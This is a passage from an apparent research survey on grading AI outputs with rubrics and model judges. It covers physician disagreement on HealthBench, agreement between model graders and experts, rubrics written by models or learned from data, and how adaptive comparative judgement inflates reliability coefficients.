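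Physicians seem to disagree about as often over criteria for a single case. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine and had two physicians judge a model's reply to each. On 911 criteria that both judged, they agreed 75.6% of the time (kappa 0.51).

### The ceiling set by physicians' disagreement

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. The highest agreement a grader could reach with a random physician is therefore between 77.5% and 87%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across cases. The upper limit applies if, on every case, 13% of physicians would dissent from the majority. Two random physicians would then disagree about 22.6% of the time, but a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with a random physician 87% of the time. The lower limit applies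 if physicians are unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the rest. Two random physicians would then disagree 22.5% of the time, and no grader could agree with a random physician more than 77.5% of the time. We cannot narrow this range much, because 94% of the cases had only two physicians.

Excluding unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case, or on chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. When they tried to predict disagreement from features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording, their best result was only slightly better than guessing. No physician graded the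 same case twice, so the data cannot show how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves.

Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the user's question left out relevant context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. In the warfarin example, physicians might disagree over whether a good answer had to ask about the man's kidneys, which he never mentioned. A benchmark designer could supply the missing facts, but this would probably reduce disagreement only slightly, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

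Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 reflects physicians' disagreement more than any weakness of the model. Later tests of other graders give some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, needed a grader for an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, and compared five candidates on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. The table covers only the verdicts on which the physicians agreed with each other:

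| Grader | Agreement where physicians said "met" | Agreement where physicians said "not met" | Average of the two | Agreement over all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% | 79.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% | 81.6% |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% | 87.4% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% | 88.7% |
| Always "met" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 85.2% |

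GPT-5 rejected 30% of the criteria that the physicians considered met, and Llama-4 Maverick accepted 55% of those they considered unmet. Two physicians sometimes agree by chance, so a few of these mismatches may not be grading errors. But chance agreement would not explain why GPT-5 was too strict and Llama-4 Maverick too lenient.

Overall agreement is a poor guide to choosing a grader, since always answering "met" beats GPT-5 by 13 points. When agreement is averaged across the two kinds of verdict, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are level, and Llama-4 Maverick is last of the five. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because the share of criteria it passed was within four points of the physicians' 77%, while GPT-5's share was nearly 19 points too low. GPT-5 would therefore give the same answers much lower scores, so a developer who changes graders cannot compare new scores with old ones.

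Very high agreement rates need the same scrutiny. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. The tasks involve electronic patient records, so more of the criteria may have a plain yes-or-no answer than in HealthBench. The rate also depends on how many criteria the responses met, and one model wrote all the responses.

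*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a fairer design. Three senior physicians graded the same answers, and the study scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. It accepted the model grader if its macro F1 was at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the condition easier to meet.

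### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Physicians are expensive, so developers often use several model judges instead. If the judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and rewriting the unclear parts might make it more accurate without new human labels. Han and Kim tested this idea in October 2026 in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in a version-controlled protocol before the evaluation began, but did not use an outside registry.

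The panel consisted of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded 400 news summaries from the SummEval dataset, 1,000 items from HealthBench and 360 chat replies from the USR Topical-Chat dataset, all of which already had human ratings. Grading with six versions of each rubric, plus some repeat runs, took 129,770 requests.

Han and Kim first had an editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split the guidelines for the summaries and chat replies into clauses. They used HealthBench's 34 criteria unchanged. The judges assessed a fifth of the data against every clause. The editor then rewrote the 23 clauses on which the judges disagreed most, after seeing the items they had disagreed on and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it attached examples on which all five judges had agreed. As a control, the editor rewrote 23 of the remaining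 clauses, chosen at random, in the same way. The rewriting did not use human ratings.

The table shows the change in agreement after rewriting the contested clauses, with 95% confidence intervals. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's rank correlation for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rank correlation for the chat replies.

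| Dataset | Among judges, against the original rubric | Among judges, against the control | With people, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

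On SummEval, the judges' alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting random clauses barely changed alpha, so the editor's choice of clauses mattered. But the study did not detect any improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts. Neither the fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench nor the rise in alpha on the chat replies was significant after correction for nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test of the method, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

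Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could not know which reading of an ambiguous clause the human raters had in mind. It could choose a clear reading that was not theirs, and all five judges would follow it. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting contested clauses than after rewriting random ones, by 0.007 to 0.022, though every interval included zero. The data do not rule out a small benefit, such as a gain of 0.02 on SummEval. The panel was less varied than its size might suggest. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, and on SummEval those three judges agreed with each other more (a weighted kappa of 0.71) than three small models from different companies did (0.58).

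A simple model shows how judges can agree more without becoming more accurate. Let Q be quality and S some irrelevant feature that all judges like, such as length. Both are in standard deviations and independent of each other, and each judge adds noise of its own:

score = 0.5 × Q + 0.7 × S + noise

Suppose each judge's score is 0.5 times an answer's quality, plus 0.7 times S, plus independent noise, where S is a trait that all the judges reward but that is uncorrelated with quality. If quality, S and the total score each have a variance of 1, any two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74 with each other, but only 0.5 with quality. If a clearer rubric raises the weight on S to 0.8 and reduces the noise enough to keep the score's variance at 1, the correlation between judges rises to 0.89, while the correlation with quality stays at 0.5. Averaging the scores of more judges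 under the original weights reduces the noise but not the effect of S, so even with an unlimited number of judges, the average would have a correlation of only 0.58 with quality.

In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, clinicians and several older language models used the same rubric to grade replies to patients' messages. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all preferred the replies of a GPT-4-based assistant to clinicians' drafts on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy. The clinicians did not prefer the assistant's replies on all four criteria. Without their grades, someone could have taken the agreement among three companies' models as confirmation that the assistant's replies were better.

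Disagreement among judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on a yes/no criterion, at least one must be wrong. Han and Kim mention that another 2026 method, CalibratedRubric, removed the criteria on which judges disagreed, and that agreement with human labels then rose on a different dataset. Removing a criterion doesn't require guessing what it meant, which may be why this worked better than rewriting. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide how to resolve them.

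### What better graders and better rubrics change

A capable model with a rubric from experts can grade about as well as a careful layperson. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested five grading methods on school essays, biology answers, an AI agent's attempts to order DNA, and models' responses to harmful requests. Experts had already scored everything with numerical rubrics. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric into one prompt, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale. On the harmful requests, the error fell from 35% to 10% with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

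The 9 to 25 points measure the gain from using a better model, not what a rubric adds, because both graders in each comparison had the same rubric. The weaker grader was GPT-4.1 nano for the DNA orders and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, for the harmful requests. Dev and colleagues also paid a few non-experts to grade with the same rubrics. GPT-4.1's error was three points lower than that of three administrative assistants on essays, and not significantly different from that of three research assistants on biology.

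*RubricsTree* (2026), a system for grading personal health assistants, comes closer to measuring the value of the rubric by comparing detailed criteria with a set of general principles already in commercial use. Agreement with a panel of six experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 with the general principles to 0.79 with the detailed criteria. On questions about health data, the detailed criteria agreed with the experts perfectly (a kappa of 1.00), so that part of the test may have been small or easy. The result supports using detailed criteria, although the test came from their developers.

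More elaborate rubrics did not reliably help in the RAND study. These are GPT-4.1's average errors as a percentage of the scoring scale, so lower is better:

| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Separate call for each listed item | not tested | 14.4 | 8.6 | not tested |
| Model's breakdown into subcriteria | 13.6 | not tested | not tested | 23.5 |
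| Model's rewrite of the rubric | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |

The evidence on grading each criterion in a separate call is mixed. In the RAND study, separate calls helped the weaker graders on biology answers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16%, but made all five graders worse on the DNA orders. Dev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues in which separate calls tended to bring model graders' judgements closer to people's on essays and instruction-following. The models in the RAND study are now well over a year old.

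Concrete examples seem to improve agreement a little. According to Han and Kim's summary, *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, found that adding examples to criteria improved agreement with people, while having a language model elaborate on the criteria reduced it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested examples on university chemistry answers that teaching staff had graded. Showing the grader five graded answers raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts, correcting 54 wrong verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, had reached 86.8% in earlier work after training on graded answers, so a developer with many expert grades may get better results by training a model on them than by putting a few in a prompt.

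Agreement also depends on the grading scale, partly because exact matches are easier with two options than with several. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded scales, where it was within one step of the label 85% to 93% of the time. The difference in exact matches does not show that yes/no criteria are better. Agreement on the naturalness scale was 0.72 by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, compared with an ordinary kappa of 0.64 for factual accuracy.

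The wording of the grading instructions can matter even when the criteria stay the same. In an exploratory comparison, Han and Kim found that HealthBench's official grading template gave a macro F1 0.062 lower than their plainer version. But a general rewrite of the rubrics changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Graders can also misapply negated criteria. A reply meets one HealthBench criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Given a reply made up entirely of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that it failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict. A designer could avoid this by asking whether the reply contains follow-up questions and giving that criterion a negative weight.

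### Whether the criteria capture quality

A grader can apply a criterion exactly as experts would even when the criterion is wrong. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a benchmark on drugs for kidney disease, the same investigator set the prescribing rules, wrote the cases and reference answers, and was the main rater. A second rater graded the models' output against the investigator's reference answers, so the paper describes the two raters' agreement as "rubric-application reproducibility, not rubric-validity agreement". When the investigator graded the answers again without seeing an AI model's draft grades, the kappa between the two rounds was 0.97, which shows that the investigator graded consistently but not that the rules were correct.

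Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with a plain Japanese translation of the HealthBench criteria and with a version that physicians had adapted to Japan. The adapted version replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119 and foreign treatment guidelines with Japanese ones. Under the plain translation, a grader could apply a criterion faithfully and still mark down advice that was correct in Japan. Among the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work.

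The ranking of the 18 models changed much less, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82 between the two versions. Someone who only wants to know which model is better might never notice the problem. It matters more to a developer who uses the scores to select individual answers or for training.

Physicians' answers can also score badly on a medical rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Chinese benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case. Hospital physicians answered 285 of the cases, and their answers met 34% of the criteria on average when graded by other physicians. Eleven language models, graded by GPT-5.1 on the whole benchmark, met between 40% and 52%. OpenAI's models also outscored doctors on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

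The models may give better advice, but a list of 30 criteria also favours an answer that mentions everything over one that covers the few points a patient needs, and doctors tend to write briefly. The comparison in *ClinConsensus* is also loose, because different graders scored the physicians and the models, and the physicians answered only a sample of the cases. A better test would be to show other physicians both answers, without saying who wrote them, and ask which one they would want the patient to receive.

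*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench's criteria more directly. People wrote and weighted them without recording why one point should count for more than another, and nothing formally ties a criterion to the strength of the medical evidence behind it. The paper proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. That would make a criterion's source easier to check, but it would not show how much the criterion matters to a particular patient.

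Hisada and colleagues also cite work showing that rubric graders can miss errors that whoever wrote the rubric did not foresee. Suppose answer A in the warfarin example added the false claim that paracetamol is safe at any dose. Following that advice could destroy the man's liver, but the answer would still score 0.92 because no criterion mentions the dose of paracetamol. A physician who filled in the same five rows would agree with the grader on every one.

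## Where rubric criteria come from and what learned rubrics capture

HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write its criteria, and few developers can hire experts for every new task. Many developers instead have a language model write the criteria. The model may work from the task alone, from rubrics for similar tasks, or from examples of better and worse answers. A learned rubric takes its criteria or their weights from data such as preference pairs or expert texts.

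### Criteria from a prompt

The easiest way to get a rubric is to describe the task to a language model and ask for one. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) told Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to act as a physician and list what a good reply to a HealthBench question should do and avoid, with points for each item. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if complications arose. The physicians' rubric for this question has 14 criteria, several of them specific to her situation. One gives points for advising her to massage the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth, and another takes off ten points for suggesting manoeuvres she cannot perform on herself during labour.

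The model's ten criteria, such as recommending transfer to a hospital and listing danger signs, are sensible but general. Five of them mistakenly assign negative points to good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency, so a reply that met all ten would gain 17 points and lose 17. The mistake may be common, since physicians' replies to 300 HealthBench questions averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics.

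Dhole then added retrieval. A second model helped find the 20 HealthBench questions most similar to the new one, and the prompt included them with their physician-written rubrics as examples. These examples reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the model's rubric from 56% to 41%. The rank correlation between replies' scores under the two rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.50. Random examples had already raised it to 0.47, so choosing similar questions added only about 0.03. The correlation reached 0.55 when Dhole also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning before writing a rubric.

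Fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics brought its wording closer to theirs than random examples did, but gave a slightly lower correlation, 0.46. Rubrics with similar wording can evidently still score answers differently.

Retrieval also made rubrics more repetitive. They often rewarded advice to transfer the patient and separately penalised its absence, which counts the same idea twice. The method extends experts' work, but it still needs them to have written rubrics for similar questions.

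For scientific research, *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* draws its criteria from publications instead. Its system, AutoSciRub, breaks a loosely worded task into separate scientific goals, consults relevant literature and the available data, and writes criteria before a research agent starts work. The agent uses them to plan its work and then to revise its report. Average scores rose by two to three points on the ResearchClawBench benchmark and by 16.8 points on 20 tasks from AstaBench. These gains are only weak evidence that the rubrics measure quality, because a checklist that would rank finished reports badly can still remind an agent to run a necessary analysis.

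### Criteria from better and worse answers

A model that writes a rubric from the task alone has to guess what will separate good answers from poor ones. Preference pairs give it evidence, since each pair contains at least one difference that mattered to whoever made the choice. *OpenRubrics* (2025) shows a model the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt, has it write criteria that explain the choice, and keeps only the rubrics that reproduce the original preference.

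*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, adds criteria during training, because a fixed rubric cannot list faults that appear only after a model has started learning from it. The method repeatedly compares the model's current answers with those of a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. Many of these concerned transparency, practicality, organisation or reasoning. The paper reports improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics alone.

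The choice of answer pairs limits what the criteria can capture. Comparing a careful answer about warfarin with a careless one might produce the criterion "warns about bleeding", which every decent draft meets. A selector choosing among strong drafts needs criteria that came from comparing strong drafts with each other.

Some methods therefore keep revising the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) counts ChaseTail, from *Chasing the Tail*, among these, and proposes another that needs only a question as input. By default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes answers, edits them to create pairs, compares each pair and revises the rubric, for up to ten rounds. The method uses no human preferences, so the rubric mostly makes explicit that model's existing preferences.

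### From pairs to weights

In an invented example, physicians compare 20 pairs of answers to the warfarin question. A model reads the pairs and proposes two criteria: that the answer lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care, and that it is thorough. The grader treats the longer answer in each pair as the thorough one. The physicians don't care about length, but listing signs takes words, so answers that list them are usually longer.

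| How the two answers differ | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One lists the signs and is also longer | 12 | It wins 9 |
| One lists the signs, but the other is longer | 4 | The one with the signs wins 3 |
| Both or neither list the signs, and one is longer | 4 | The longer one wins 2 |

A simple way to weight a criterion is to subtract its losses from its wins. Answers that listed the signs won 12 comparisons and lost 4, which gives a weight of 8. Longer answers won 12 and lost 8, which gives a weight of 4. Length therefore gets a third of the total weight, although it didn't influence the physicians. The rubric would still agree fairly well with them on ordinary answers. But if every draft lists the signs, only length separates them, and the rubric always selects a longer one.

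Fitting both weights together solves the problem in this case. If an answer's Bradley–Terry strength is the weighted sum of its criteria, the best fit gives the signs a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, and length a weight of 0. But this result depends on the eight pairs in which the two features did not both favor the same answer. If one verdict had been different, so that the longer answer won three of the last four pairs instead of two, the weights would be 0.97 and 0.30, giving length almost a quarter of the total.

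Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, learn weights from fewer than 100 human ratings of single outputs. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes 17 candidate metrics, including ten single criteria and five more detailed rubrics.
2. A search selects 30 candidates from these and from a bank of 48 existing metrics.
3. A regression ranks the candidates by how well they predict the human ratings, keeps five and weights them.
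4. A report lists the weights and correlations, so that a person can remove metrics that make no sense.

The regression is a form of partial least squares. It first rescales every metric to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X is the table of rescaled scores and y is the list of human ratings, it finds the weights w that maximise

cov(Xw, y)², with the squares of the weights adding up to 1

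The solution weights each metric in proportion to its own correlation with the ratings. This works even with more metrics than ratings, when ordinary regression has no unique answer. But like subtracting losses from wins, it gives weight to length whenever length accompanies something people value, and it gives full weight to each of two criteria that express the same idea.

In small samples, a metric can also correlate with the ratings by luck. If all 30 candidates were irrelevant and independent, the best-looking one would typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with 80 ratings. Ryan and colleagues warn about this risk. With fewer than 80 ratings, their software uses only the metrics that the model wrote for the task, which seem to be less noisy.

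With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics was tested on five kinds of output, and its Kendall correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.15 for code edits to 0.38 for product descriptions. If there were no ties, 0.38 would mean ordering 69% of pairs as people did. AutoMetrics did better than a single judge prompt on all five, but the difference was clear only for code edits, where one existing metric did nearly as well (0.14). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it failed on travel plans, with a correlation of −0.03. On the three datasets large enough to test, results stopped improving after about 80 ratings, so collecting more would not have fixed the weak correlations.

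Ryan and colleagues also learned metrics for an airline service agent from 200 practice runs with known results. Two of the five selected metrics had negative weights, and the software removed them. The runs covered only 25 tasks, so a regression could easily pick up peculiarities of those tasks. Still, tuning the agent's prompt with the remaining three metrics raised its success rate on 25 new tasks from 60% to 72%. Tuning with the known results had a similar effect, raising the rate to 68%, give or take 11 points.

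### What model-written criteria miss

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written criteria in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They chose pairs on which superficial judging tends to fail, for example because the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long or has better formatting. For each task, two annotators each wrote a rubric from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged the two, usually into four to six yes/no criteria. The table shows how often seven judge models picked the answer that people preferred.

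| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics beat the judges' own by 26 percentage points on average. The paper gives the gap as 27%, but that figure is also in percentage points. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the rise from 57.8% to 84.9% is 27 points, or a relative gain of 47%.

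The models' rubrics often missed requirements that the instruction left unstated. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another in all cases, which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this and say which cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular software libraries, and the judge rejected the honest answer as incomplete. Another user asked what 120,000 would come to after 30 years of saving, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The gap between the model and human rubrics was largest on safety questions, where a good answer may be a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on 25% of these with its own rubric and on 91% with the human one.

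Across five methods of generating rubrics, 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched no human criterion. Some of these may have been reasonable, but they gave weight to things the annotators did not consider essential. Sampling more rubrics hardly helped. Gemini-3-Flash scored about 57% with either four or 32 sampled rubrics, while adding two randomly chosen human criteria per task raised its score to 75%.

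Even with human rubrics, the judges chose wrongly on 15% to 27% of pairs. One judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but still chose it for its better explanation. In another case, both answers met every criterion, so the judge made up a new one to break the tie. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a later attempt to bring models' rubrics closer to human ones, leaves fewer ties to break by having the judge compare the answers on each criterion as well as decide whether each one passes.

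The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to mislead. The human rubrics also took more work, since each had two annotators and a reviewer, while the model made a single attempt. Human rubrics can also be worse than automated ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics from an automated method won 70% of their matches against other rubrics for the same scientific questions. Rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and human-written rubrics from an earlier project won 28%.

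Later results on the same benchmark are hard to compare with these. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, counts a comparison only if the two answers' rubric scores differ by more than 0.10. This keeps 51% of the 3,441 comparisons for its own method and 62% for *OpenRubrics*, so the two accuracies are measured on different sets of pairs. They also exclude close cases, on which someone choosing between two drafts still needs a verdict.

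### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Developers can also learn a rubric from experts' finished work, without asking any expert to judge an answer. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume that good published writing is better than what current models produce, and look for criteria under which the published writing scores higher. In their main task, they remove a section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from a computer science paper and have a model write a replacement of similar length.

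Standard judging favoured the model's replacement over the human author's version. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two directly, they preferred the model's in 64% to 85% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With ordinary model-written rubrics, the model's version won every time. These rubrics tended to list the paper's specific claims and results, so a section that restated the whole paper scored well, and the human author's lost points for leaving things out.

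Li and colleagues therefore optimised the instructions for writing rubrics:

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and writes a rubric according to the current instructions.
2. A judge scores the human section and a model's replacement against that rubric.
3. An optimiser model receives the average gap between the two scores, along with the cases that went wrong, and rewrites the instructions to widen the gap.
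4. After seven rounds, the procedure keeps the instructions that worked best.

The optimiser is prompted to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The instructions have a maximum length, so the optimiser cannot keep adding criteria. Eight papers were used for learning and five for validation. On the validation papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections. The learned criteria reward concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

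Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote the rubrics and the replacements and also did the judging, so the gap might have depended on its quirks. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 as the judge, and the gap in favour of the human sections was 1.79 points, compared with 1.35 under Muse Spark. The criteria still need a capable judge. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored model writing above human writing on two other tasks, continuing stories and writing Wikipedia sections.

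A rubric that separates human from model writing might only detect who wrote a text. To check this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of high, medium and low writing quality. The gaps in favour of the human papers were 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 respectively. A rubric that detected only authorship would have no obvious reason to show larger gaps for better-written papers, so the criteria seem to capture some of what makes writing good. But if a language model sorted the papers by quality, the check shows only that two model-based measures agree.

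The check also doesn't rule out an effect of authorship, because even the weak human papers outscored GPT-5.6. If those papers were no better than GPT-5.6's writing, 0.37 of the 1.39 points, or about a quarter, would be due to authorship alone.

Later rounds give a stronger reason for doubt. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on the first set of rubrics, then learned a second set to separate human writing from the trained model's, and later a third. In this table, human writing scores 10 by definition:

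| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The second rubrics put the trained model far below the human authors, as intended, but put the other three above them. The first and second rubrics therefore conflict on whether GPT-5.6 writes better than the experts, so at least one set is a poor measure of quality in general. Each set probably captures mainly the faults of the model it was designed to expose. Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score on the three sets, so a model cannot do well by satisfying only one set. This also favours the human authors, who score 10 on every set.

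A rubric can produce a wider gap without being better at measuring quality. When the model could see the human section while writing the rubric, the gap under GPT-5.6 grew from 1.79 to 2.49, possibly because the criteria described that particular text. Length can also distort the scores. Without a length limit, models wrote sections up to three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher, so Li and colleagues imposed a limit.

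Some evidence also suggests that the learned rubrics capture more than human style. After training on the story rubric, Qwen3.5-27B wrote sentences averaging 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 before training. A rubric that detected only human style should have penalised this, but the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. In a small blind comparison, Li and colleagues preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's by 19 to 1, and its paper sections by 16 to 2. The rubrics therefore seem to reward something that readers value, although the only readers were the researchers themselves, and they compared two versions of a model rather than a model with a human author.

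The approach also needs human examples that are better than the model's output, and some fields may not have them. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' answers met fewer criteria than those of the language models, perhaps because doctors write briefly. A rubric learned to favour the physicians might reward brevity whether or not it helped patients. A more direct test of whether a rubric rewards human authorship would be to see if it scores human texts higher than model texts when readers who didn't know who wrote them had rated both equally good.

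## Tests of pairwise judgements and tournament rankings

In a pairwise comparison, the judge can consider faults that no rubric lists, but also has more freedom to favour features that should not count.

### The case for comparing

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they judge them one at a time. For example, their estimates of one object's weight vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. Education researchers applied the idea to work that is hard to mark, such as essays. In comparative judgement, teachers see two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale.

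Comparison also removes differences in strictness. Whitehouse and Pollitt point out in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that a severe marker and a lenient one can give two essays different marks but still agree on which is better. They had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error. Barber writes in *Five go marking an exam question* that advocates typically claim a reliability of more than 0.93 for the method, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional mark schemes.

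These figures do not show that comparison itself helps, because several judges usually see each essay and a model combines their verdicts, whereas an ordinary mark usually comes from one examiner, with no model involved. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, therefore ask whether the gain comes from the extra judgements and the statistics. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, argue that the literature treats the method's psychological basis superficially. Thurstone's principle is also easier to accept for weight, which is a single quantity, than for essays, which can be better in one respect and worse in another.

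### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which software matches essays whose estimated quality is similar. Barber compares this to a Swiss tournament. The idea is to save effort, because a match between a brilliant essay and a hopeless one reveals little. The usual reliability coefficient is meant to give the share of the spread in estimated strengths that reflects real differences:

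reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations with adaptive pairing in which random verdicts produced reliability coefficients above 0.8, when the coefficient should be about zero.

Some essays win their first few matches by luck, and the software then matches them mostly with each other. Early winners rarely meet early losers in matches that would expose the luck, so the gap between the two groups stays in the estimates. Further matches within each group still reduce the calculated standard errors. If the estimates have a variance of 5 and an average squared standard error of 1, the coefficient is 0.8, even if all the essays are equally good.

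Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing but 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, so the share of variance due to error was 18%, not 3%. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, but its scale correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks than the adaptive study's did, so it was no less valid.

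*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments can greatly increase the bias in estimated strengths, and that the errors may also change the order of the essays. The company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive because of concern about inflated coefficients. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating adaptive methods of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes a later fix by the team behind the original software.

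Researchers can also use split-halves reliability, one of two common coefficients examined in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies. They split the judges into two groups, fit a scale to each group's verdicts and correlate the scales. The coefficient would not reveal a bias that both groups share. Someone running a Swiss tournament of AI outputs could enter several copies of one answer under different names. If the copies finish far apart, much of the spread in the ratings is spurious.

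### Irrelevant features in comparisons and in single scores

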